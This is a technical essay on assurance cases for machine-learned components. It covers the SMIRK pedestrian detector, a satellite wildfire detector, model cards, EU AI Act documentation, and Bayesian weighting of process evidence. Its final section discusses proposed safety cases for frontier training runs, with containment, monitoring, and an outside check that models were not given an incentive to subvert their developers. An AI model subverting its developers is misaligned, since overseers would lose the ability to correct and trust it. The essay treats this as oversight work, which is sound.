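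The three human figures in the verification data acted out the same scenarios, so each accounts for about a third of the images. On that basis, the complete system missed about 9% of the images of the road worker within 50 metres. This exceeds the 7% limit, although the overall miss rate of 3.2% meets it. Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and found that SMIRK met them. The misses may also be consecutive, because once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as an anomaly. In the system tests, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, including four with the road worker, so the danger may be limited to particular angles or distances.

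An entry in the six-part form would have listed missed pedestrians as an affected requirement, which would have given the team a reason to test the autoencoder on unfamiliar clothing before verification. The internal test could not have shown the problem, because its pedestrians were a woman and a man in ordinary clothes, who added only 20 misses within 50 metres.

The written learning argument is less thorough than the evidence. Its only justification that the internal test results show compliance is the results themselves. Borg and colleagues also dropped the AMLAS claim about the development process, keeping only those about the type of model and its parameters. The autoencoder comparisons would have belonged under the dropped claim.

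The project largely removed the record of who had contributed what, because its industrial partners were highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. Reviewers can still follow the evidence through the saved versions of the project's files, but they have nobody in particular to ask why training stopped after 10 passes.

### The satellite wildfire alert

A safety case for a satellite wildfire detector shows how decisions outside training affect what the log has to contain. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applies AMLAS to a neural network on eight small satellites that looks for fires in each image and sends a short text alert to the ground. The University of York's *Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*, from the same project, covers this detector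 and a second one that maps burnt areas on the ground.

The case for putting a network on the satellite is based on transmission time. An image takes up 20.4 megabytes and an alert 5 kilobytes. In an eight-minute pass over the ground station, a satellite could send about 30 images, whereas 30 alerts take 0.12 seconds. Anybody can check this comparison with the obvious alternative of sending the images. It justifies using some network on board, but it does not help to choose which one.

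The limit on false alarms also comes from a comparison with an existing satellite fire service, FIRMS, which averages 52 false alerts a month. The system may raise no more than that. The network works on single images, so to set its threshold a developer needs to know how many images the satellites take. If they take 4,000 images of the region a month, the limit allows false alerts in 1.3% of images, and if they take 40,000, it allows them in 0.13%. The log entry for the threshold should give the number of images assumed, because adding satellites would make the threshold wrong even if the network stayed the same.

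The requirement to identify 95% of active fires needs the same care. A fire can spread over several images, and a network that finds it in one may miss it in the others, so the entry should state whether the 95% counts fires or images. The requirement to locate a fire within 200 metres is easier to convert, since it allows an error of 20 pixels at 10 metres per pixel. It is stricter than the 375 metres or 1 kilometre that FIRMS achieves.

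Hawkins and colleagues give less evidence that the training data will resemble the data seen in operation. The training images come from two existing satellites, Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8, and the new satellites are planned to have similar orbits and to record the same bands of light. Designing the system around the data is better than hoping that the data will fit. But the new satellites would fly at 450 kilometres, whereas Sentinel-2 flies at 786 and Landsat 8 at 705. The log should record any step that corrects for the difference in altitude, such as resizing the images, and how much the score changes without it.

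### What developers write down when nobody checks

Outside safety engineering, the usual record of a model is a model card, a short document published with the model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the format, which includes the developers' decision thresholds and their reasons for choosing them. Few cards include these. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in *What's Documented in AI?* Developers filled in the training section most often, in about three-quarters of cards, while fewer than a fifth had anything on evaluation or on limitations.

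A high completion rate for the training section of model cards may partly reflect how many developers use Hugging Face's training software, which can write a card automatically with the learning rate, batch size and random seed filled in. Under the model's description and intended uses, the software inserts a note that more information is needed, and many developers publish the card as it stands. The standard template also has no field for rejected alternatives or the reasons for choices, so a complete card can still lack what makes a log useful in a safety case.

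These developers mostly publish for other developers, without a regulator or an assessor, so the figures are weak evidence of how a car manufacturer keeps its records. The figures do suggest that developers record what a tool fills in automatically and skip what takes thought. A team could therefore set its tracking tool to block a new run until the developer has entered a reason and an expected result. Developers in a hurry will enter something like "test", but a reviewer can count those entries.

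### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act will soon require the provider of a high-risk AI system to draw up technical documentation before putting the system on the market. Under Annex IV, this documentation must cover the steps taken to develop the system, including any pre-trained systems used and how the provider modified them. It must also cover "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", what the system optimises for, the relevance of its parameters, and any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements. Test reports must be "dated and signed by the responsible persons".

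A good model development log would supply most of the information needed for Annex IV of the EU AI Act. Annex IV does not require a record of rejected alternatives, the number of runs or the failures, so a provider could comply and still leave out much of what a useful entry contains. It also does not require the provider to record reasons at the time of each decision, so a company could write the whole document shortly before launch. The Act separately requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but those automatically record events during the system's use, not its training.

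These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The Act as adopted in 2024 leaves cars to the EU's vehicle approval rules, so Annex IV does not directly apply to the stop-sign detector. However, when the Commission writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include the technical documentation. A manufacturer that keeps full log entries now is less likely to have to reconstruct its reasons later.

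For systems that Annex IV covers, the provider has to keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The documentation is much less useful if the data it refers to is no longer available. When the SMIRK project needed a permanent home for its 185 gigabytes of images, none of the partners volunteered, and the project found one only after long negotiations with a national non-profit organisation. A company should settle who will store the training data, and who will pay for it, before the first log entry refers to that data.

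## Judging how much the training argument adds to safety

Keeping a full model development log takes developers' time and years of storage, and a manufacturer could spend the same money on more testing. Software engineers faced a similar choice earlier, when they disagreed about whether to judge safety-critical software by how it was written or by how it behaved.

### Prescribed steps and direct evidence

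IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4. SCSC Newsletter's *Software SILs* explains that engineers came to use a level both as a target for dangerous failures and as a label for a suitable set of development methods. The SIL 1 target is between one dangerous failure in 10 years and one in 100 years. The methods include reviewing code and testing every branch of it, and they are stricter at higher levels. A team that has followed the methods for a level may conclude that its software also meets the failure target, but that is a separate claim.

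McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, asked how much evidence there is that risk varies with the level, and questioned some of the assumptions behind the standards. He saw potential advantages in judging software on evidence about the product instead, and outlined work on frameworks for choosing that evidence.

The standards prescribed steps partly because testing could not show that the targets were met. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* mentions a failure probability of 10⁻¹² per hour for some railway applications. To support that figure with 95% confidence by testing alone, a team would need about 3 × 10¹² failure-free hours, or some 340 million years.

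A committee of the US National Academies favored direct evidence in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). It asked developers to make explicit claims about how dependable their software is and to support them with evidence that outsiders can examine. The committee thought a rigorous process was essential for keeping that evidence trustworthy, but did not accept the process alone as proof.

Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly had taken a middle position a year earlier in *Process and Product Certification Arguments* (2006). They wanted safety cases to rest on evidence about the product, but pointed out that doubts about where the evidence came from can undermine it. A test report is weak evidence if nobody knows who ran the test or whether the tool worked. They therefore proposed adding a process argument for each item of evidence. AMLAS, which Habli helped to write, attaches its learning argument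 in a similar way. An important difference is that the AMLAS argument mostly concerns how people made the model, whereas Habli and Kelly were concerned with how people produced the evidence.

Aviation is the best example for defenders of process. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, observed in *New Challenges in Certification for Aircraft Software* (2011) that the industry's process-based standard, DO-178B, seems to work, since airliner software had an excellent record, but that nobody knows quite why. The reason may be the prescribed steps, or it may be that cautious companies change proven designs slowly. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 show that a process for turning requirements into code offers little protection against a bad requirement. The flight-control software was working as designed when it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty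 sensor.

Engineers have not settled whether following a process leads to reliable code. In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (2025), an exchange on a system-safety mailing list, Derek Jones called this idea a belief and questioned the evidence for it. One respondent cited Tokeneer, an access-control system of about 10,000 lines that engineers built with the US National Security Agency, and recalled that people had later found two bugs in it. That is a good result, but the developers used methods that let them establish properties of the code itself, so it supports evidence about the product at least as much as evidence about the process.

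### What carries over to a trained model

In ordinary software development, each process step is usually meant to catch a particular kind of defect. For example, a reviewer who compares a function with its requirement may notice that the programmer wrote "less than" instead of "at most". Reviewers have no comparable defect to look for in a detector's weights.

Coverage testing also loses most of its value for neural networks. For critical aircraft software, tests have to exercise every statement in the code. A neural network performs nearly the same multiplications on every image, so one photograph of a stop sign could exercise almost all of its code, and engineers still wouldn't know whether the network recognizes stop signs in fog.

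Steps for checking the ordinary software around the model still apply. Code review can catch a loss function with the wrong sign, and version control can show that the file in the car is the one the team tested. These steps are worthwhile because such mistakes are common, but a team can avoid them all and still train a detector that fails at dusk.

The aviation industry has decades of flights as evidence that its standard works, whatever the reason. Detectors whose developers followed AMLAS have no comparable service experience, so an assessor cannot argue from good results that stage 4 must be useful.

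The required failure rates also differ, and this difference favours product evidence. SR1, the detection requirement, allows misses in 5% of frames, which a team can check with about a thousand signs. Railway engineers cannot check a target of 10⁻¹² this way. Testing becomes difficult again when the requirement concerns missing a sign altogether. If the car may miss only one sign in 100,000, the team needs about 300,000 signs without a miss to show this with 95% confidence, and few teams will collect that many.

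Some engineers would reject these calculations altogether. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* argues that software defects differ from random hardware failures, and that the statistical methods rest on unwarranted assumptions that make the predictions too optimistic. A detector with fixed weights should give the same answer to the same image every time, but which images the car meets is a matter of chance. A miss rate therefore applies only to particular roads, weather and cameras, and an assessor who uses it for another country is making the kind of assumption these critics object to.

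### Objections to training arguments

Sceptics have three good objections to counting a training argument as safety evidence.

The developers write the training argument themselves, choose what to record, and want the model released. An assessor can partly address this conflict of interest by checking facts such as the number of trials against computing records. Nobody can check the developers' reasons that way, so an assessor should give unsupported reasons little weight.

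Sceptics are right that hardly any finding could refute an argument that follows the pattern as printed, because almost any competent team could call its choices "appropriate". Most of the value of a training argument comes from log entries where the team recorded what result would have reversed its decision.

A careful team can produce an unsafe model, but on its own this is a weak objection to using development records as evidence of safety, because an unsafe model can also pass a test. All evidence short of a proof is compatible with the claim being false. Evidence is better the less often it appears when the claim is false, and nobody has measured this for the entries in a development log.

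The defenders' arguments start from the weaknesses of testing, one of which is that tests are finite. A sceptic can answer that the team should collect more signs, which is right for SR1 but not for a target of one miss in 100,000.

Tests also miss some conditions, and the development data usually has the same gaps. Defenders of training arguments tend to understate this problem. The log helps here only if the team did something during training that bears on unfamiliar conditions.

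Developers can defeat a test by submitting models until one passes, even in independent verification. Somebody has to record how many models they submitted, and that record is process evidence.

The training argument can also help show whether the team reduced risk far enough, which testing alone cannot do. British safety law generally expects people to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which can mean doing better than a fixed limit if the improvement is cheap. A detector that meets SR1 with 96% might still breach this principle if the team could have reached 98% by using larger images. Only a record of the alternatives can show whether the team looked for such improvements. McDermid concluded that applying ALARP to software involves fundamental difficulties that neither process nor product evidence can readily resolve, because nobody can say how much risk a given step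 removes. The difficulty is smaller for a detector because the team can at least measure how much each alternative changes the miss rate, though it still has to judge how a lower miss rate affects accidents.

### How much a piece of process evidence weighs

Process evidence has weight only if it is likelier to turn up when the model is safe than when it is not. Bayes' theorem makes this exact. For a piece of evidence E, and a model that is either good or bad,

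P(good | E) / P(bad | E) = [P(E | good) / P(E | bad)] × [P(good) / P(bad)].

The first bracket on the right is the likelihood ratio. If a good model and a bad one are equally likely to come with a neat log, the ratio is 1 and the log should not change anyone's confidence in the model.

Suppose a good detector misses one stop sign in 1,000 and a bad one misses one in 100, where a miss means that the detector finds the sign in none of the frames. An assessor initially thinks the two are equally likely. The team then produces process evidence that is four times as likely with a good detector as with a bad one, so the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, and the probability of "good" rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Each sign the detector finds multiplies the odds by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009.

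| Signs tested without a miss | Probability of "good" without the process evidence | With the process evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 300 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | Over 0.999 | Over 0.999 |

With 30 signs, nearly all the confidence comes from the process evidence. With 1,000 it makes no practical difference. The arithmetic also gives an exchange rate between the two, because n clean signs are worth as much as the process evidence when

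(0.999/0.99)ⁿ = 4,

which makes n about 153. If collecting 153 more signs costs less than producing the evidence, the team should collect the signs.

The rate depends on how often the bad detector misses signs. If it missed two in 1,000 instead of ten, the same evidence would be equivalent to about 1,380 clean signs. Process evidence therefore matters more as the targets become stricter, which is why aircraft makers rely on it so heavily.

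A single miss also outweighs the process evidence. A bad detector is ten times as likely as a good one to miss a sign, so one miss divides the odds that the detector is good by ten, while the process evidence multiplies them by only four. After 30 signs with one miss, the probability that the detector is good is 0.12 without the process evidence and 0.34 with it. Assessors should remember these figures when a team cites its careful training to explain away a miss.

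The weak point of the example is its ratio of four, which is invented. Estimating the ratio properly would require records of many finished projects, showing which ones had the evidence and which models turned out well. Nobody seems to have collected such records for machine learning, and McDermid raised much the same question about the older standards. Until they exist, an assessor can only try several values. If a claim is convincing with a ratio of 10 but not with a ratio of 2, it needs more tests.

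Self-reporting lowers the ratio. Suppose the team really did keep its test drives separate in 80% of the projects that end with a good detector and 20% of those that end with a bad one, which gives the ratio of 4. If half of the teams that did not do so write the entry anyway, it will appear in 90% of the good projects and 60% of the bad ones. The ratio is then 1.5, and the probability that the detector is good rises only from 0.5 to 0.6. A spot check by an outsider could bring the ratio most of the way back to 4 with little effort.

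Multiplying ratios like this is valid only if the process evidence and the test results are independent once we know whether the model is good, and often they are not. For example, if the main support in the log for the chosen learning rate is that the model then did well on the internal test, the assessor has already counted that result and should not count it again.

### Process evidence about the tests

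The most useful process evidence tends to be about the tests rather than the model. Suppose a team's procedure yields detectors with a true detection rate of either 97% or 94%, each with probability 0.5, and a detector passes if it scores at least 95% on 1,000 independent frames. A 97% detector almost always passes, while a 94% detector passes about one time in ten. If the team trained only one candidate and it passed, that result is about ten times as likely with a 97% detector, so the probability that the procedure yields 97% detectors rises from 0.5 to about 0.91.

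If the team tested 20 candidates and reported the one that passed, the chance of a false pass is 88%, as calculated earlier for independent errors. The ratio then falls to about 1.1, and the probability is only 0.53.

The number of candidates has hardly any bearing on whether the detector is safe, but an assessor needs to know it to judge how strong the test evidence is. The same is true of leakage between the development data and the test data. If the detector was developed using the same junctions as the test, a bad detector is nearly as likely to pass as a good one, and 10,000 frames can provide no more evidence than 10. Habli and Kelly's original idea of a process argument for each item of evidence fits these cases better than a general claim that development was sufficient.

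### A condition missing from the data

Some uncertainty remains however many tests a team runs in the conditions it has filmed. For example, a good detector and a bad one might perform identically in all of those conditions, but on snow-covered signs, which the team has not filmed, the good one misses 1 in 100 and the bad one misses half. Any result from a test without snow is equally likely for both detectors, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 whether the team tests 30 signs or a million.

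An assessor who starts at a probability of 0.5 therefore stays there. Process evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the probability to 0.8, where it would remain whatever the tests show. This is the strongest case for a training argument, because no result from the existing test data could raise the probability.

At a probability of 0.8, the expected miss rate in snow is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%, or 10.8%. Without the process evidence it is 25.5%. The evidence more than halves the expected rate, but both rates are too high to let the car drive itself in snow. Finding ten snow-covered signs without a miss would multiply the odds by (0.99/0.5)¹⁰, about 926, and raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.999. A week spent photographing signs in snow and testing the model on them could therefore add more to this part of the safety case than the whole log.

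So process evidence matters most for conditions that a team cannot film or has not thought of. For those conditions, evidence of general carefulness has a ratio close to 1, because even a careful team that lacks snow images will have trained its detector without them. The evidence has to address the specific gap, for example by showing that training on synthetic snow improved results on a few real photographs.

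For conditions nobody has listed, a team can run an experiment on its own procedure. It trains the detector again with fog left out and tests it in fog, then does the same for rain, glare and so on. If the detector copes in 5 out of 6 cases, a standard estimate called the rule of succession puts the chance that it copes with a seventh at

(5 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 0.75.

The formula assumes that the seventh condition comes from the same pool as the other six. That is doubtful, since the team picked those six because it already knew about them, so I would treat 0.75 as an upper estimate.

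Evidence of this sort describes the training procedure rather than the particular model in the car. What it can show about that model is limited by underspecification, in which models that differ only in their random seed behave differently in unfamiliar conditions. If only 80% of the models that a procedure produces cope with snow, evidence about the procedure alone cannot justify a probability above 0.8 that the model in the car does.

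### When the assessor's starting belief is vague

No real detector is simply good or bad, and few assessors could write down a full probability distribution over miss rates. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way round this. The assessor commits to one or two modest beliefs, and the calculation then uses the least favourable distribution that fits them. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues set out the approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). If an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the probability of failure is at most y, the worst case for the next demand on the system is a failure probability of

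x + y − xy.

With y = 0.001 and confidence of 0.5, the worst-case probability of failure is 50.05%. Raising confidence to 0.8 lowers it to 20.08%. Before any testing, the doubt x accounts for nearly all of this probability, because in the worst case the system always fails if the doubt is justified.

Testing removes the extreme cases first, since a detector that always fails would fail the first test. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the miss rate is at most ε, and wants to know how confident to be that it is at most b, which is a looser limit. The least favourable distribution puts all of θ exactly at ε and all the doubt just above b. After n signs without a miss, the confidence is at least

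θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With ε = 0.001 and b = 0.01, this is the calculation in the table of good and bad detectors. The table's figures therefore apply beyond the case of two kinds of model. They are the lowest confidence an assessor with that starting belief should have that the miss rate is no worse than 1 in 100, whatever the rest of the assessor's beliefs.

If the requirement is ε itself, so that b = ε, the terms in n cancel and the formula gives θ. Suppose an assessor begins 50% confident that the detector misses no more than one sign in 1,000, and will commit to nothing else. Even after the detector finds a million signs without a miss, the assessor is entitled to no more than 50% confidence. This is because the least favourable distribution puts the other 50% of the probability just above 1 in 1,000, where no test can tell the difference. In practice the assessor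 would rule this out by committing to something further, for example that the miss rate is unlikely to fall in such a narrow band. But the starting belief still needs a source, and for a new detector the training argument is one of the few available.

Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied this approach to neural networks in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They combined partial prior knowledge from activities in the network's lifecycle, including verification, with failure data from operation, and computed the worst-case prediction. Their method is close to what an AMLAS assessor needs, but it requires someone to express the knowledge from lifecycle activities as a number.

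Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, acknowledge the difficulty. Some of them had already published a Bayesian model for combining prior knowledge with operational testing, and they note that it did not say where to obtain the knowledge. Their answer is to measure the finished network. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often each cell occurs in use (the operational profile), estimate the share of inputs in each cell that the network gets wrong, and add up:

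λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ.

Here Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, λᵢ is the fraction of inputs in that cell that the network misclassifies, and λ is the probability that the network misclassifies a random input. Measuring a fraction differs from the usual robustness check, which determines only whether any small change to an image can fool the network. Dong and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no result is less useful because every practical application tolerates some risk.

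A coarse version, with invented figures and three groups of images in place of thousands of cells, shows how the sum behaves.

| Condition | Share of images in use | Share the network gets wrong | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90% | 0.2% | 0.18% |
| Rain | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Fog at dusk | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| All | 100% | | 0.47% |

One percent of the images produce more than 40% of the errors. If the car drives somewhere foggier, where fog at dusk makes up 5% of images and daylight 86%, λ rises to about 1.3% with the same network. The estimate therefore depends on how accurate the operational profile is, and for images a team has to infer the profile from the data it has collected. A condition missing from the data gets a share close to zero, so the estimate largely misses the errors it causes, as an ordinary test would.

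The method also requires every input in a cell to have the same correct answer, which Dong and colleagues ensure by keeping the cells small relative to the distance between images of different classes. Real images have so many dimensions that nobody can examine all the cells, so the team samples some and estimates the rest. Their case studies used a simulated underwater vehicle and a physical ground vehicle, which are very different from a car on a public road.

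The method works for any pre-trained network, so its formula does not depend on how the developers trained the network. The accompanying safety argument defends the four steps of the assessment. A good reliability model therefore replaces part of the training argument with measurements and leaves the rest to the choice of a prior.

### Removing the claims one at a time

An assessor with a finished safety case can find out what the training argument contributes by removing each claim and seeing what changes, without calculating any ratios.

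1. Read the verification results first and write down a level of confidence for each requirement, before opening the development log.
2. Take one claim, or better, one entry in the log behind it. Strike it out and assume nothing about its subject either way.
3. Check whether any result in the case is now worth less, and whether any condition has lost its only support.
4. Put the entry back, suppose that it is false, and check again.
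5. If either check made a difference, find the cheapest test that could do the same job as the entry.

The fourth step catches something that the third can miss. Most readers will assume there was no leakage if a case doesn't mention it, so striking out the statement about leakage may seem to change nothing. Supposing the statement false shows how much they were relying on that assumption. If an entry makes no difference in either step, the team can move it to an appendix.

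Here are some entries that a stop-sign team might have, in a case that also includes independent verification.

| Entry | Claim | If the assessor strikes it out | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other driving projects have used YOLO | G4.5 | No change | No change |
| The detector is weakest on signs under 20 pixels wide | G4.5 | Verifiers lose a lead | Verifiers test too little elsewhere |
| The learning rate was 0.01 | G4.6 | No change | The log is unreliable, but the detector is the same |
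| Neighbouring settings also met SR1 in fog | G4.6 | Less confidence in fog | The pass in fog may have been luck |
| 20 candidates took the internal test | G4.7 | Nobody knows the right pass mark | The internal test may be worth little |
| No junction appears in both development and internal test data | G4.7 | The internal test loses most of its weight | The score is too high |

G4.5, the claim about the type of model, usually adds least to the safety argument. Once verifiers have tested the detector on a thousand signs, the reasons for choosing YOLO hardly matter in the conditions they tested. The entry about small signs is still useful because it helps verifiers choose what to test. Hawkins and colleagues ask the verification team to examine boundary cases and cases known to be problematic, which developers are most likely to know. Passing this information to verifiers does not threaten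 independence, as passing it from verifiers to developers would.

How much G4.6, the claim about hyperparameters, adds depends on how many signs the verifiers tested. Suppose the entry about neighbouring settings has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the verifiers tested 40 signs in fog without a miss. With the same good and bad detectors as before, the probability that the detector is good in fog is 0.59 without the entry and 0.85 with it. In daylight, with 1,000 signs tested without a miss, the entry adds almost nothing. The team should focus its work on G4.6 on the conditions where signs are scarce.

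Settings that go into the car with the model, such as the confidence threshold and the input width, are a special case because they are part of the product. They belong in the description of the model that the verifiers tested, and the team should not leave them to G4.6. If the log is the only place that records the threshold, striking out the log makes it unclear which detector the test results describe, because the same weights with another threshold would find a different set of signs.

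G4.7, the claim about the process, can add the most to the safety argument, almost entirely through the entries about candidates and data. SMIRK's developers dropped this claim from their published safety case, but their test results remained valid because independent verifiers had used human figures that the detector had never seen. Without verification of that quality, dropping the claim would have greatly weakened the test evidence. I would split G4.7 into one claim that the team has counted every candidate and kept its data separate, and another covering the remaining decisions. Reviewers could then spend their time on the first.

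The removal test can mislead when two claims back each other up, because removing either one changes nothing but removing both would make the case fail. An assessor who plans to cut several claims should first check whether the case holds with all of them removed.

### When the training run is the hazard

Training a stop-sign detector hurts nobody, so the training argument can only support other evidence. The largest AI models, however, can act on computers during training, so claims about how the run is set up bear directly on the hazard, and an assessor who disregarded them would have little other evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as "an aspirational north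 star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not deployment, as The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. To address self-reporting, the proposal requires a member of another team to write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, lets each senior reviewer veto the run, and gives auditors enough access to check the contents, according to Bu Shuqing in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, would examine four claims, the first being that training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers. Apollo is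 to have training data, checkpoints and records of interventions, though OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence. A claim that outsiders have the material to try to refute is stronger evidence than most of what a development log contains.
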